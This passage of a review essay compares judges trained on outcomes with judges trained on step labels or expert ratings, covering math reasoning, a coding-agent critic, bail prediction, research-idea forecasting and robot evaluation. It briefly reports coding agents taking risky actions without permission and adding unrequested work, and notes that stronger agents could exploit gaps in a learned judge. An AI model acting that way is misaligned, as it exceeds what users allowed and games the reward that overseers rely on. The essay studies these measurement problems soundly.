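There seem to be two reasons for this order. First, answer checks give a 1 to solutions that reach the right answer by luck, which teaches the judge to accept faulty reasoning. The large judge could catch many of these solutions. Second, even an accurate verdict on a whole solution doesn't show where the mistake is. If a twenty-step solution fails, the judge can learn which step was wrong only by comparing the solution with many others. On hard problems, nearly every attempt contains a mistake somewhere, so one more 0 adds little information.

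Uesato and colleagues found almost no difference in final answers between their two judges, with error rates of 14.8% and 14.1%. Lightman and colleagues attribute this to the number of labels used. Their own results suggest that a few step labels work about as well as many outcome labels, which is roughly the comparison in the earlier experiment, and that step labels work better once there are enough of them.

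### How often it happens now

*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) classifies the ways wrong reasoning can lead to a right answer. An error may have no effect on the answer, as when a solver finds x = −5 instead of 5 but the question asks for |x|. A solver may also apply a rule without checking that it holds, or benefit from a numerical coincidence. In a "miracle step", the correct result appears after reasoning that doesn't lead to it, perhaps because the model has memorized the answer.

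Estimates of how often correct answers come with unsound reasoning vary widely. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to check solutions to 500 MATH problems and found that correct answers and sound reasoning almost always went together. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) had people check 117 solutions to olympiad-type problems, all with correct answers, and found sound reasoning in 49.6%. None of the 13 solutions to International Mathematical Olympiad problems had sound reasoning.

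Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, tested newer models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) on hard physics questions. Of the 154 solutions with the right answer, 24 (16%) contained a false step. This counts any false claim, including harmless ones, and the lead author had to settle the label in 16 of the 24 cases. The study also asked eight AI models to look for errors, with and without the correct answer. Having the answer raised the share of faulty solutions they caught by 30 percentage points when the conclusion was wrong, but there was no sign of improvement when the conclusion was right. An answer key is therefore little help in finding faulty solutions that reach the right answer, which outcome labels mark as correct.

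### What has changed since 2025

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves a limit on how much harder it is to learn from outcome labels than from step labels, even though outcome labels don't locate mistakes. The method fits rewards for individual steps so that they add up to the recorded total for each attempt. With H steps per attempt and n attempts, the error in predicting how well a new policy will do grows no faster than H^(3/2)/√n, other things being equal. Doubling the number of steps therefore requires at most eight times as many attempts for the same guarantee. The attempts must also cover the situations the new policy will meet and the actions it will take.

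However, the theorem assumes that the recorded total is correct. A lucky solution breaks that assumption because it gets full marks despite a faulty step. So the proof addresses the difficulty of finding mistakes, but not the effect of mistakes that the label doesn't reflect.

Judges trained on outcome labels can now choose among finished solutions about as well as judges trained on step labels. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (Gan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared judges on MATH problems, averaging over six language models and several numbers of attempts. A judge trained on outcomes chose correctly 73.9% of the time, compared with 69.1% for a judge trained on human step labels. The two had different training data, and an AI model had already filtered the outcome data to remove many cases where the answer and the reasoning didn't match. A third judge, trained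 on far more step labels, chose correctly 74.1% of the time.

Step labels helped Gan and colleagues' own judge more with locating errors than with choosing solutions. This judge learns from both kinds of label and allows for solvers that correct their earlier mistakes. Without step labels, its accuracy at choosing solutions fell by 0.2 points, while its score on ProcessBench, which tests finding the first wrong step, fell by 9.6 points.

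Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, got much better results on the same test by having the judge reason in writing. Their judge, a small language model, examines a solution, marks each step as valid or not, and predicts whether the final answer is right. Training rewards only the prediction about the final answer. Training on 3,200 solutions with outcome labels raised the judge's ProcessBench score from 60.3 to 85.2 out of 100. Two earlier outcome-only methods reached 41.5 and 45.3 with 197,000 solutions, and an older judge trained on human step labels reached 56.5. The gain depended on the written reasoning. In a related model, training improved the score by 13.9 points with written reasoning and 0.7 points without it.

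Training made the judge much better at finding errors but only slightly better at selecting solutions. When it picked the best of eight solutions, 73.3% of its choices were right, compared with 72.8% before training. One weaker model got better at predicting final answers but worse at finding errors, apparently because it had learned a shortcut for telling that a solution was wrong without identifying why.

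The evidence is more mixed when developers use these labels to train the solver. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), a small model's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 33% to 64% with rewards for each step and to 54% with rewards for final answers. Gan and colleagues found the opposite on a wider set of tests. Training on final answers raised average accuracy from 59.2% to 63.0%, but accuracy was only 59.0% when they added rewards from the judge trained on human step labels. A possible reason is that step scores can favour fluent but wrong solutions. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports this problem and recommends using step scores only to compare solutions with the same outcome.

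All of this work relies on a close link between the steps and the result. In mathematics, one uncorrected mistake usually ruins the answer, so checking the steps helps a judge predict whether the answer is right. Fan and colleagues also trained judges on the work of AI agents that search for information and use software tools, but there accuracy at finding the first error rose by only 2.5 to 5.4 points on average. Agents often fail because they leave something out or gather too little evidence, in which case the record may contain no wrong step to find.

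## Can an outcome-trained judge assess coding agents in real use?

When a coding agent works for a real user, there is no answer key, and often there are no tests to show whether it did what the user wanted. Wang and colleagues trained a judge, which they call a critic, for this situation. They used records of people working with OpenHands, an open-source coding agent whose makers took part in the study. In these conversations, a user may make several requests and the agent may make several mistakes before anyone merges any code.

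### Which work gets the credit?

Suppose the user with the calendar problem asks for a fix, finds that the fix has stopped the reminders, asks the agent to repair them, and then merges the result. The merge suggests that the conversation as a whole went well, but it doesn't show which part of the agent's work was good. The researchers therefore divided 38,241 conversations into 151,837 segments. A segment starts with a message from the user and ends when the agent declares it has finished, so the fix and the repair are separate segments.

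Two outcomes serve as labels. The merge label records whether the project merged the pull request, and every segment linked to that request gets the same label. Code survival is the share of added or modified lines that remain in the merged version, calculated separately for each segment.

If the first segment changes 40 lines and the second replaces 16 of them with 20 new ones, 24 of the first segment's lines remain, so its survival is 24/40 = 0.6. The second segment's survival is 20/20 = 1, and the merge label is 1 for both segments.

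Survival correctly gives the faulty fix a lower score, but it relies on matching text. The software looks for the same line in the same file, so a good line counts as lost if the user rewords it or moves it to another file.

Most segments have neither label. Only 9,750 (6%) have a merge label and 5,349 (4%) a survival label. After the researchers set some of these aside for testing, 4,266 survival labels remained among 150,290 training segments, or just under 3%. A segment got a survival label only if it produced code that the researchers could trace to it, and they left doubtful cases unlabelled. The labelled segments are therefore not a random sample. For example, if the agent failed so badly that nobody saved its code, the failure doesn't appear in the survival data.

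### Filling the gaps with labels for behaviour

To make use of the unlabelled segments, the researchers had OpenAI's o3 annotate every segment for 24 features. Thirteen are faults in the agent's behaviour, such as misunderstanding the request, skipping tests, or repeating the same failed action three or more times. Nine describe the user's reply, including its mood and any request to undo the work. The other two cover technical breakdowns. The researchers did not show o3 whether the code had survived or been merged.

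The critic, a small language model, learns to predict the features of every segment and the outcome of the few that have one. The hope is that learning to recognise features such as skipped tests or a misunderstood request also helps it predict success.

On benchmarks, the features correlate with success. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024) introduced SWE-Gym, a similar collection for training. Both use tests to decide whether a patch works. Attempts that o3 marked as incomplete had a success rate 21 percentage points lower on both benchmarks.

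In real work, the same mark made almost no difference (+1 point). Success rates were 13 points lower in sessions with a request to remove or revert work, and 5 points lower in those with a misunderstood request. But they were higher in sessions with some other supposed faults, by 6 points for repeating failed actions and for mishandling files, 5 points for taking risky actions without permission, and 4 points for adding things nobody had requested. Perhaps users persist through long, messy sessions when they badly need the code.

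### How well did the critic predict real outcomes?

The table below gives two results for each version of the critic. The AUC measures how well the critic predicts the label it was trained on, for segments of real work it hadn't seen in training. In best-of-8 selection, the critic chooses among eight attempts at each SWE-bench task, four by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four by Claude Opus 4.5. The results cover only the 148 tasks where some attempts passed and others failed, since the choice makes no difference on the rest.

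| What the critic learned from | Features added? | AUC on real outcomes | Best-of-8 success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark runs only | Not applicable | 0.48 (merge), 0.45 (survival) | 45.6% |
| Merges | No | 0.64 | 57.1% |
| Merges | Yes | 0.58 | 72.1% |
| Survival | No | 0.65 | 63.6% |
| Survival, success if every line remains | Yes | 0.69 | 73.8% |
| Survival, success if at least half remain | Yes | 0.54 | 72.1% |
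| Survival, exact share | Yes | 0.51 | 45.6% |
| Random choice | – | 0.50 | 57.9% |

Even the best critic predicted outcomes only modestly well. Its AUC of 0.69 means that it ranked a random failure above a random success 31% of the time. At the study's cut-off, 60% of the segments it accepted were successes, compared with about 54% of all segments. It also rejected 13% of the successes.

The survival critic's AUC of 0.69 and the merge critic's 0.58 don't establish the researchers' conclusion that survival is a better training signal than merging. OpenHands' *Learning to Verify AI-Generated Code* (2026) repeats the comparison. Each critic was scored on a different label, and one label may be easier to predict. The gap also depends on the features, which raised the survival critic's AUC from 0.65 to 0.69 but lowered the merge critic's from 0.64 to 0.58. Without them, the critics are 0.01 apart.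 With 1,000 to 1,600 test segments, chance alone could shift each figure by about 0.03 in either direction. Scoring both critics on both labels would be a fairer comparison.

The researchers say they prefer survival partly because it records partial success. But the best critic counted a segment as successful only if every line remained, and the version trained on the exact share of lines that remained was no better than guessing. Their other reasons seem more plausible: survival is tied to a particular segment, and it may depend less on whether a reviewer was available.

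Some of what decides whether a pull request is merged is missing from the session. *Merged, Not Measured* covers 1,262 pull requests in which agents tried to make programs faster. Projects merged 31–37% of these where the agent had a weak record or none with them, and 70% where it had a good one. The merge rate also rose, from 33% to 84%, with the share of other agent-written pull requests that the project had merged. A critic that reads only the session cannot take this history into account. Submitters also performed 78% of the merges of agent pull requests and 58% of the merges of human ones themselves, according to *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026).

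A simpler model can partly predict merges without judging the code. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2026) gave a standard statistical model facts such as the length of the title and description, the project's popularity and the size of the change. The model predicted merges with an AUC of 0.676. The data were different, so it might not match the OpenHands critic, but a baseline of this kind would have shown how much the critic gains from reading the work. The model's accuracy of 92.0% is misleading, because always predicting a merge would have been right 91.8% of the time.

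### Do benchmark runs teach the wrong lesson?

The critic trained only on benchmark runs had an AUC slightly below chance on real work, and even on SWE-bench itself its choices were worse than random ones. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that passing tests is a poor guide to success in real use.

The training set was also small, with 4,238 attempts from SWE-Gym. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) found that judges trained on fewer than 5,000 attempts could make worse choices as the number of candidates grew. One bad attempt with too high a score is enough to make a judge choose wrongly, and such an attempt is more likely to appear when there are more candidates. This could explain the 45.6% on SWE-bench.

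It is a weaker explanation for the failure on real work. Adding real data with only 4,266 survival labels raised the AUC from 0.45 to 0.65, even without the features. This large gain from a modest amount of the right kind of data supports the researchers' main claim.

### Choosing among attempts

The best critic's gain of 15.9 points over random choice applies only to the 148 tasks with mixed results. Over all 500 tasks, the gain is about 4.6 points, from 73.2% to 77.8%. That is still useful to someone who can run eight attempts, but it is weak evidence of how well the critic judges real work. The version that counted a segment as successful if half its lines remained was barely better than guessing on real outcomes, with an AUC of 0.54, yet its success rate in selection was almost as high as the best critic's. For selection, the features seem to have mattered more than whether success was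 defined by merges or by survival.

When the critics chose among four attempts, their results differed between the two models. The survival critic without features beat random choice by 7.0 points on Sonnet's attempts but fell 8.1 points below it on Opus's, apparently because it had learned signs of success that didn't carry over from one model to the other. The best critic, which had the features, beat random choice by 3.9 points on Sonnet's attempts and 2.6 on Opus's.

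Those gains are far smaller than the 15.9 points from the combined pool. One reason may be that choosing from the pool is partly a choice between models. A judge that favours the more successful model will do well on tasks where the two differ, even if it can't tell that model's good attempts from its bad ones. The version trained on the exact share of surviving lines may have tended to favour the less successful model. It was slightly better than random within each model's attempts (+1.8 and +0.4 points) but 12.3 points worse than random on the pool.

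A user can also save money by stopping at the first attempt that scores above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the best critic needed an average of 1.35 attempts instead of eight, with a reported gain of 17.7 points over random choice. However, the benchmark-only critic also gained 12.9 points, even though it did worse than chance when choosing among eight attempts. Some of the reported gain may therefore come from how the measure works.

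### Choosing training data

The critic did less well at picking examples to train an agent on. The researchers made three training sets of 3,673 segments each and used each set to train a model that initially solved 46.6% of SWE-bench tasks. The model solved 46.2% after training on randomly chosen segments, 47.8% after training on the segments the critic scored highest, and 50.4% after training on segments whose code had all survived.

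The critic's 1.2-point gain amounts to six more tasks out of 500, which could easily be luck. Observed survival gave a gain of 3.8 points, or 19 tasks. Where the outcome is known, a developer should probably use it directly. The critic is meant for the other 96% of segments, and there is little evidence so far that its scores help much with training on them.

The study shows that the critic can extract some information about real outcomes from an agent's session. It doesn't show whether the critic would be better or worse than human raters or a comparison-trained reward model, because neither judged the same segments.

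OpenHands has nevertheless put the critic to use. In *The Verification Stack*, Wang and Smith (2026) describe a system in which a low score can stop the agent or make it try again before a person reviews the code. They report "high accuracy" but give no new figures, and OpenHands calls the feature "highly experimental" in its documentation. If the score is wrong, another attempt does little harm, but stopping the agent may throw away good work. Wang and colleagues recommend keeping people involved and treating the score as one signal among several.

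### Judges trained on test results

Most other outcome-trained judges for coding agents learn from test results, which give every attempt a label. An early one, from the SWE-Gym team, raised an agent's success on SWE-bench Verified from 20.6% with a single attempt to 29.8% by choosing among eight attempts and 32.0% by choosing among sixteen. Shum and colleagues trained a judge on much more data, up to 100,000 attempts. By choosing among 32 attempts, it raised one agent's success from 51.6% to 62.0% and a stronger agent's from 67.0% to 74.6%.

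In their comparison, the SWE-Gym judge had AUCs of 0.78 and 0.75 on the same two agents, close to the new judge's 0.78 and 0.77. But the attempts it chose succeeded only 51.2% and 65.4% of the time, slightly less often than a single attempt would have.

Training on several agents' work may help a judge assess all of them. When Shum and colleagues added a Claude model's attempts to the training data from the agent they were testing, AUC rose from 0.785 to 0.804 for one agent and from 0.727 to 0.751 for the other. But selection improved by 1.0 point for the first agent and worsened by 0.8 points for the second.

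### Newer agents and written criteria

A judge can also work from written criteria without training on outcomes. In *Agentic Rubrics* (2026), Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues had an agent explore a project and write a checklist for judging patches to it. The checklist scores had an AUC of 0.886 against hidden tests.

*Before the Rollout Ends* (Yao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compares several approaches on two newer models. The OpenHands critic it includes is an older one from 2025, trained on test results. The figures are success rates on SWE-bench Verified with eight attempts.

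| Method of choosing | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 58.6% | 64.5% |
| OpenHands critic from 2025 | 57.8–60.4% | 63.4–64.6% |
| Judge from Shum and colleagues | 61.6% | 67.6% |
| Checklists from Raghavendra and colleagues | 62.8% | 65.6% |
| Best result from Yao and colleagues | 67.6% | 71.4% |
| Perfect choice | 76.2% | 78.6% |

The older critic was hardly better than chance. Yao and colleagues suggest that trained judges perform worse when the model or the software around it changes. The checklists had a different problem. Several attempts tied for the highest score on 57% of tasks with Nemotron and 89% with Qwen.

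The researchers also gave a language model the behavioural features from the 2026 OpenHands study as a list of criteria. The attempts it chose succeeded 58.4% and 62.0% of the time, no better than attempts chosen at random. The trained 2026 critic may use the features more effectively, but this experiment did not test it.

In Yao and colleagues' own method, a language model compares unfinished attempts at a task, writes criteria for telling them apart, and continues the most promising ones. It can consult written lessons from earlier tasks where its verdicts disagreed with the test results. Recorded outcomes therefore still inform the judge, but through advice rather than training. The comparison somewhat favours this method, because the lessons came from other tasks in the same benchmark and because the method also decides which attempts to continue.

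The lessons didn't always carry over between models. On a sample of 100 tasks, lessons from Qwen's attempts improved Nemotron's results by 1 to 2 points, but lessons from Nemotron's attempts lowered Qwen's by 5 to 7.

A critic can also help an agent improve an attempt in progress. Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Steer, Don't Solve*, trained small models to imitate the advice that Claude Opus 4.6 gave to coding agents every few steps. The advice raised six agents' success on SWE-bench Verified by 5.6 to 16.0 points. They kept advice from failed attempts in the training data because failure often depends more on the agent than on the advice. Such a critic learns another model's judgement and doesn't predict outcomes.

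### Learning from the user's next message

Users' replies could provide more labels than merges or survival. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) studied 125,528 conversations between software engineers and a coding assistant at their company. A language model classified each reply by what it implied about the assistant's previous work, and labelled 20.0% negative, 3.5% positive and 76.6% neutral. Nearly a quarter of replies carried some judgement. Most of these judgements were about failures, because satisfied users tend to move straight on to their next request.

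The team chose not to train a judge on these replies. They argue that a single model would lose too much of what different users want, and that a stronger agent would learn to exploit the gaps. They trained the agent directly, raising the probability of responses that users liked and lowering the probability of those they disliked. The agent solved 59.8% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, compared with 54.2% after ordinary training on the conversations. On an internal benchmark, the figures were 28.1% and 14.8%. These results show that the replies contain useful information, but the team did not test whether a judge trained on them would have done better or worse.

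## How do outcome-trained judges compare with experts and with models of experts' ratings?

Long before anyone built judges for AI systems, psychologists were asking whether a formula could replace expert judgement. In 1954 Paul Meehl published a book on "clinical versus statistical prediction", the question of whether a clinician or an equation predicts better from the same facts about a person. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, distinguish the two methods by how they combine information. In the clinical method, a person thinks the case over, sometimes with colleagues. The mechanical method applies a fixed procedure, so the same facts always give the same prediction. For example, a university might predict applicants' grades from their test scores with an equation fitted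 to the grades of earlier students.

About 20 studies had compared expert judgment with mechanical prediction when Meehl's book appeared, and many more followed. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, by Grove, Zald and colleagues, combined the studies on human health and behaviour. Mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average, and substantially better in 33–47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. In the rest it had no large advantage, but when expert time is expensive, mechanical prediction is still preferable if it is only as accurate as the experts.

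### Why a model of an expert can beat the expert

*Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (Dawes, 1972) distinguishes "actuarial" models, which are fitted to outcomes, from "bootstrapping" models, which are fitted to a person's predictions. Actuarial models are simple precursors of outcome-trained judges, and bootstrapping models are precursors of judges trained on ratings. Both kinds predicted outcomes better than people did. This is surprising for bootstrapping models, because the weights they give the evidence come entirely from those people's predictions.

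Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, analyses when this should happen. The main condition becomes clear if one splits the expert's ratings into the part that the model reproduces and a remainder. Let R be the correlation between the expert's ratings and the model's, M the model's correlation with the outcome, and E the remainder's correlation with the outcome. For a linear model fitted to the ratings,

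expert's correlation with the outcome = R × M + √(1 − R²) × E

If the remainder is pure noise, E is zero and the model predicts the outcome better than the expert does. For instance, with R = 0.8 and M = 0.5, the expert's correlation with the outcome is 0.4. With these values, the expert does better than the model only if E is above about 0.17. That is possible because the remainder contains, besides moods and slips, anything useful that the expert noticed and the model did not receive, such as a patient's tone of voice.

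According to *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, even equations that give every fact equal weight predict better than clinical intuition. Much of the benefit seems to come from choosing relevant facts and using them the same way every time, so the success of a model of an expert's ratings doesn't prove that it has captured the expert's skill.

A model fitted to a rater's estimates removes the rater's noise but not their bias. Suppose patches of a certain kind solve the user's problem 60% of the time. A rater who likes the patches' tidy layout estimates 65% on half of all days and 85% on the other half. The root-mean-square error of a single estimate is about 18 percentage points. A model fitted to hundreds of these estimates predicts 75%, which is still 15 points too high, and more ratings from the same person won't reduce that error. Adding other raters helps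 if their tastes differ, but not if they all like tidy layouts.

A model fitted to outcomes would estimate how often such patches work. With ten recorded outcomes, its estimate is typically 15.5 points off, slightly worse than the model of the rater, because ten yes-or-no results vary a lot by chance. With a hundred outcomes, the typical error is 4.9 points. Outcomes can therefore correct both noise and bias if there are enough of them and they measure what the evaluator cares about. When outcomes are scarce, a model of a biased rater may still be more accurate.

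### Bail decisions and missing outcomes

Outcomes may also be missing for a reason. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) studies bail judges, who decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The decision depends on a prediction of what the defendant would do if released. The researchers used an algorithm to make this prediction and simulated following it. In one simulation, crime fell by up to 24.7% with no change in the number of people jailed, or jailing fell by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. Bail judges may care about more than the total amount of crime, but every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and racial disparities could be reduced at the same time.

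These are estimates from past cases rather than results of an experiment. They were hard to make because nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if judges had released them. This is known as the selective labels problem, and the invented figures below show how it can mislead.

| Criminal record | Defendants | Bail judge releases | Crimes by those released | Crimes the others would have committed if released |
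|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 200 | 100 | 10 | 50 |
| Long | 200 | 100 | 20 | 30 |

The algorithm uses only the length of each defendant's record. Among released defendants, 10% of those with short records and 20% of those with long ones committed a crime. If the algorithm must also release 200 people, it releases everyone with a short record. Naively applying the 10% rate to all of them gives 20 crimes, a third fewer than the 30 under the bail judge. In fact there would be 60, twice as many as under the judge, because the judge had noticed something in court that wasn't in the records and had jailed the more dangerous half of the defendants with short records.

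Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with this partly by relying on the fact that courts assign cases to bail judges almost at random. For example, lenient judges might release 900 of every 1,000 defendants and strict judges 800. Because assignment is almost random, the two groups of 1,000 should be alike. A researcher can take the 900 whom the lenient judges released, remove the 100 whom the algorithm rates riskiest, as if they had been jailed, and compare crime among the remaining 800 with crime among the 800 whom the strict judges released. Every outcome in this comparison is known, but it can only test jailing more defendants, because the outcomes for the 100 whom the lenient judges jailed are still missing.

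Later evidence suggests that what bail judges notice in court seldom helps as much as in the invented example. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied cases where bail judges overrode an algorithm's recommendation. Private knowledge should be most valuable in these cases, yet 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. An evaluator who could identify the other 10% might still want to keep them involved.

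The OpenHands records have a similar gap, because some of the coding agent's worst failures left no survival label. Unlike the bail study, that dataset has no random assignment to help fill the gap.

### Predicting which research idea will work

An AI system's work is often a long text, so research ideas are a closer comparison than bail records and test scores, which are short lists of facts. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, trained a language model to predict, before anyone ran the experiment, which of two ideas would work better. Each example contains a research goal and two ideas, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to ignore its safety training. The label records which idea did better on most of the benchmarks in the paper that compared them, with at least three benchmarks per pair.

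The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs and gave it summaries of relevant earlier papers. They tested it on 1,585 pairs in which at least one idea appeared after the model's knowledge cutoff. Because language models often favour whichever option comes first, an answer counted as correct only if the model chose the right idea in both orders. The trained model got 77% right. GPT-4.1 without this training got about 51%, and OpenAI's o3 did little better.

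For comparison, 25 researchers judged 45 of the harder pairs, with five experts on each pair. They took about nine minutes per judgement. The results were:

| Who predicted | Pairs correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of five experts | 22 of 45 | 48.9% |
| Best expert on each topic | 27 of 45 | 60.0% |
| Trained model | 29 of 45 | 64.4% |

The row for the best experts overstates their accuracy, because the researchers picked them by their results on these same pairs. The model leads them by only two pairs and leads the majority vote by seven, and with 45 pairs, chance alone could easily shift each percentage by 7 points. The experts might also have done better if they had thought for longer than nine minutes, as someone about to spend months on an idea would.

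Still, the experts' results cast doubt on their ratings as training data for this task. Individual experts agreed with the majority of their group 75.1% of the time, which Wen and colleagues compare to the agreement between conference reviewers. But five people tossing coins would agree with their own majority 69% of the time, since each person's vote counts towards it. The experts therefore agreed only a little more than they would have by chance, and the views they shared didn't favour the better idea, so a model of their ratings would have had little to learn from.

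Published research also has a selective labels problem. Failed ideas seldom get their own paper, so they tend to appear in print only as the older method that a new one beats. A model could therefore predict the winner by recognising which description is the paper's own proposal. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy hardly depended on whether the newer idea had won, which is evidence against the simplest form of this shortcut. They also tested 289 other superficial cues suggested by a language model, such as a more complex or specialised method. Accuracy averaged 81.3% on pairs where the cue pointed to the winner and 68.5% where it did not. The model seems to use some of these cues without depending on them entirely.

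Unpublished ideas are a better test. Wen and colleagues took 35 ideas for new prompting methods, about half from an AI system and half from human experts. Researchers had already carried out each idea, which took 103 hours on average. In the 33 cases that weren't ties, the trained model picked the winner between the new idea and an existing method 21 times (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve. If most of the new ideas failed, always picking the existing method might also have scored well, but the paper doesn't report that score. The result is encouraging, but 33 cases are too few to settle whether the model can forecast new work.

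Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, used a larger dataset and a much smaller model. They collected 11,488 pairs of ideas from public benchmark rankings and used 10,619 for training and 869 for testing. Each label came from a single benchmark, so the same idea could win on one and lose on another. After training, Qwen3-8B got 77.1% of the test pairs right, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without special training. Qwen3-8B was more accurate when the two ideas had clearly different results (about 85%) than when the results were close (71%).

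The model did much worse outside language processing, the field it was trained on. On 705 pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, it got 45.7% right, about the same as GPT-5's 46.0%. An answer counted as right only if the model chose correctly with the pair shown in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%, while guessing once per pair and keeping the same choice in both orders would score 50%. The trained models chose consistently on more than 85% of the main test pairs. If this one was equally consistent in the new fields, it was right on at most 54% of the pairs where it chose consistently.

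That test is harder because its pairs came from papers in other fields, published in 2024 or later. The main test set covers the same years as the training data, so the 77.1% on it is weaker evidence of an ability to predict future results than the same figure from Wen and colleagues. Mule's best model reached 67.5% on Wen and colleagues' test set without further training. The study had no human experts, so we don't know how experts would have done on its pairs.

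### Learning scientists' opinions instead of results

A judge of research ideas can also learn from experts' ratings. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 26 language models proposed hypotheses about questions from scientists' own recent papers. The scientists then rated the proposals from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true, and their own willingness to pursue them. The researchers obtained 25,139 usable sets of ratings from 6,749 participants.

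The researchers turned the scientists' ratings into comparisons between hypotheses rated by the same scientist, and used them to train a language model, Qwen3-14B, with the Bradley-Terry method. They added a term to make the model's scores differ more when the scientist's ratings differed more. On pairs of biology hypotheses it had not seen, the model predicted which hypothesis the scientist had rated higher 69% of the time for novelty, 62% for feasibility and 67% for probability. The best public reward model the researchers tested scored between 49% and 55% on the full set of fields.

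Bao and colleagues point out that their model's accuracy exceeds the 61% agreement they measured between independent conference reviewers. Those reviewers assessed finished papers, often in other fields, so the comparison is loose. More importantly, all these percentages measure how well one opinion predicts another. The study didn't test which hypotheses were true, so the 67% for probability isn't the rate at which the model identified the true hypothesis.

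Scientists considered an AI's hypothesis more probable and more feasible, but less novel, when it resembled one of their own. They may have been attached to their own ideas, or their ideas may have been good, making similar ones more likely to be true. This makes it hard to tell knowledge from bias in the ratings, and a model trained on them learns the preference either way. Only experiments testing the hypotheses could show whether the preference is justified.

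Expert opinion may still be the best available label for novelty. An experiment can show that a hypothesis is true without showing that it is new or interesting. A research organisation could use expert ratings to find ideas worth testing, and outcomes to learn which of them tend to work.

### Few direct contests between the two kinds of judge

None of these studies of research ideas trained one judge on ratings and another on outcomes for the same pairs. The accuracies of Wen's model (77%) and Bao's (67%) can't substitute for that comparison, because they were measured on different tasks. Direct comparisons seem to be rare, especially ones that score both judges on a measure neither was trained on.

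The old linear models provide a partial comparison. By definition, a regression fitted to outcomes has the smallest squared error of any linear equation on the cases used to fit it, so a linear model of an expert can at best match it on those cases. On new cases, the model of the expert can do better, particularly if the regression was fitted to few outcomes and picked up chance patterns in them. Goldberg's and Dawes's results show that modelling an expert often helps, but they don't show that the expert's opinion is a better label than outcomes when outcomes are plentiful.

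The experiments on mathematics come closer to a direct comparison, but their results are mixed. Lightman and colleagues found that step labels clearly beat answer checks, but Uesato and colleagues and Gan and colleagues did not. People who mark mathematics can usually see whether a step is valid, so their labels add detail without much bias. Experts guessing the result of an experiment that hasn't been run can't check their judgments this way.

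Researchers could run the missing experiment on research ideas. They could ask experts to judge the 6,000 training pairs that Wen and colleagues used, train one copy of a model on the experts' choices and another on the benchmark results, and compare the two on the same test pairs. Judging every pair once would take about 900 hours, at nine minutes per judgement. Scoring both models only on benchmark results would favour the one trained on such results, so a fair comparison would also need another measure, such as whether other researchers later adopted the idea.

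## What must a rater or a judge be able to see?

Experts who predict how an untested idea will perform lack facts that don't exist yet. Once an AI system has finished its work, most of the relevant facts do exist, but they may not reach whoever judges it. Evaluation therefore depends on what the rater sees, what the learned judge receives as input, and what the label records. For the calendar patch, the rater might see the changed lines, the judge might receive the coding agent's whole session, and the label might record whether a maintainer merged the patch. None of these includes the hour that the calendar displays.

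The effect of missing information depends on whether the rater, the judge or the label lacks it. Anything the rater can't see can't influence the verdict, so a reward model trained on such verdicts learns at best how good the work looks. If the input leaves something out, the judge's score averages over the possibilities, as it did for patches whose submitter wasn't given. If the label doesn't reflect something, training doesn't reward the judge for using it, even when it is in the input. For example, if the merges in the training data didn't depend on the hour, adding screenshots of the calendar to the judge's input won't make its score depend on the hour.

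### Robots in front of a camera

Physical tasks seem easy to judge, since anyone watching can usually tell whether a drawer is open. In *AutoEval*, Zhou, Atreya and colleagues (2025) relied on this to test robot control programs around the clock with almost nobody present. A robot arm attempts a task, such as opening a drawer, folding a cloth or putting a plastic eggplant in a sink. A classifier then determines from the final camera image whether, for example, the drawer is open, and another learned program puts the objects back for the next trial. To train the classifier, the researchers steered the robot by hand, labelled about 1,000 images of each scene, and fine-tuned a general model that handles images and text. They used a classifier only if it was more than 95% accurate, and otherwise retrained it on the images it had got wrong.

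The researchers tested six control programs on five tasks, with 50 trials for each combination. The success rates had an average correlation of 0.942 with those from tests run by people. The researchers also examined 50 trials of an eggplant task in detail and found three false successes, which they attribute to the system not resetting the scene properly. A classifier that sees only the last image can't tell whether the robot has just moved the eggplant or it was there all along.

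The automatic system also counted slightly more successes than people did, 408 against 379 in 1,500 trials. Its count was higher in ten of the 30 combinations and lower in two. The largest gap was in cloth folding, where the system counted 12 successes in 50 trials for one control program and people counted 3. People required the cloth to be at least a quarter folded along the diagonal, while the classifier only labelled it folded or unfolded. A developer who has measured a classifier's error rates can use them to correct the totals, but not the verdict on any particular trial.

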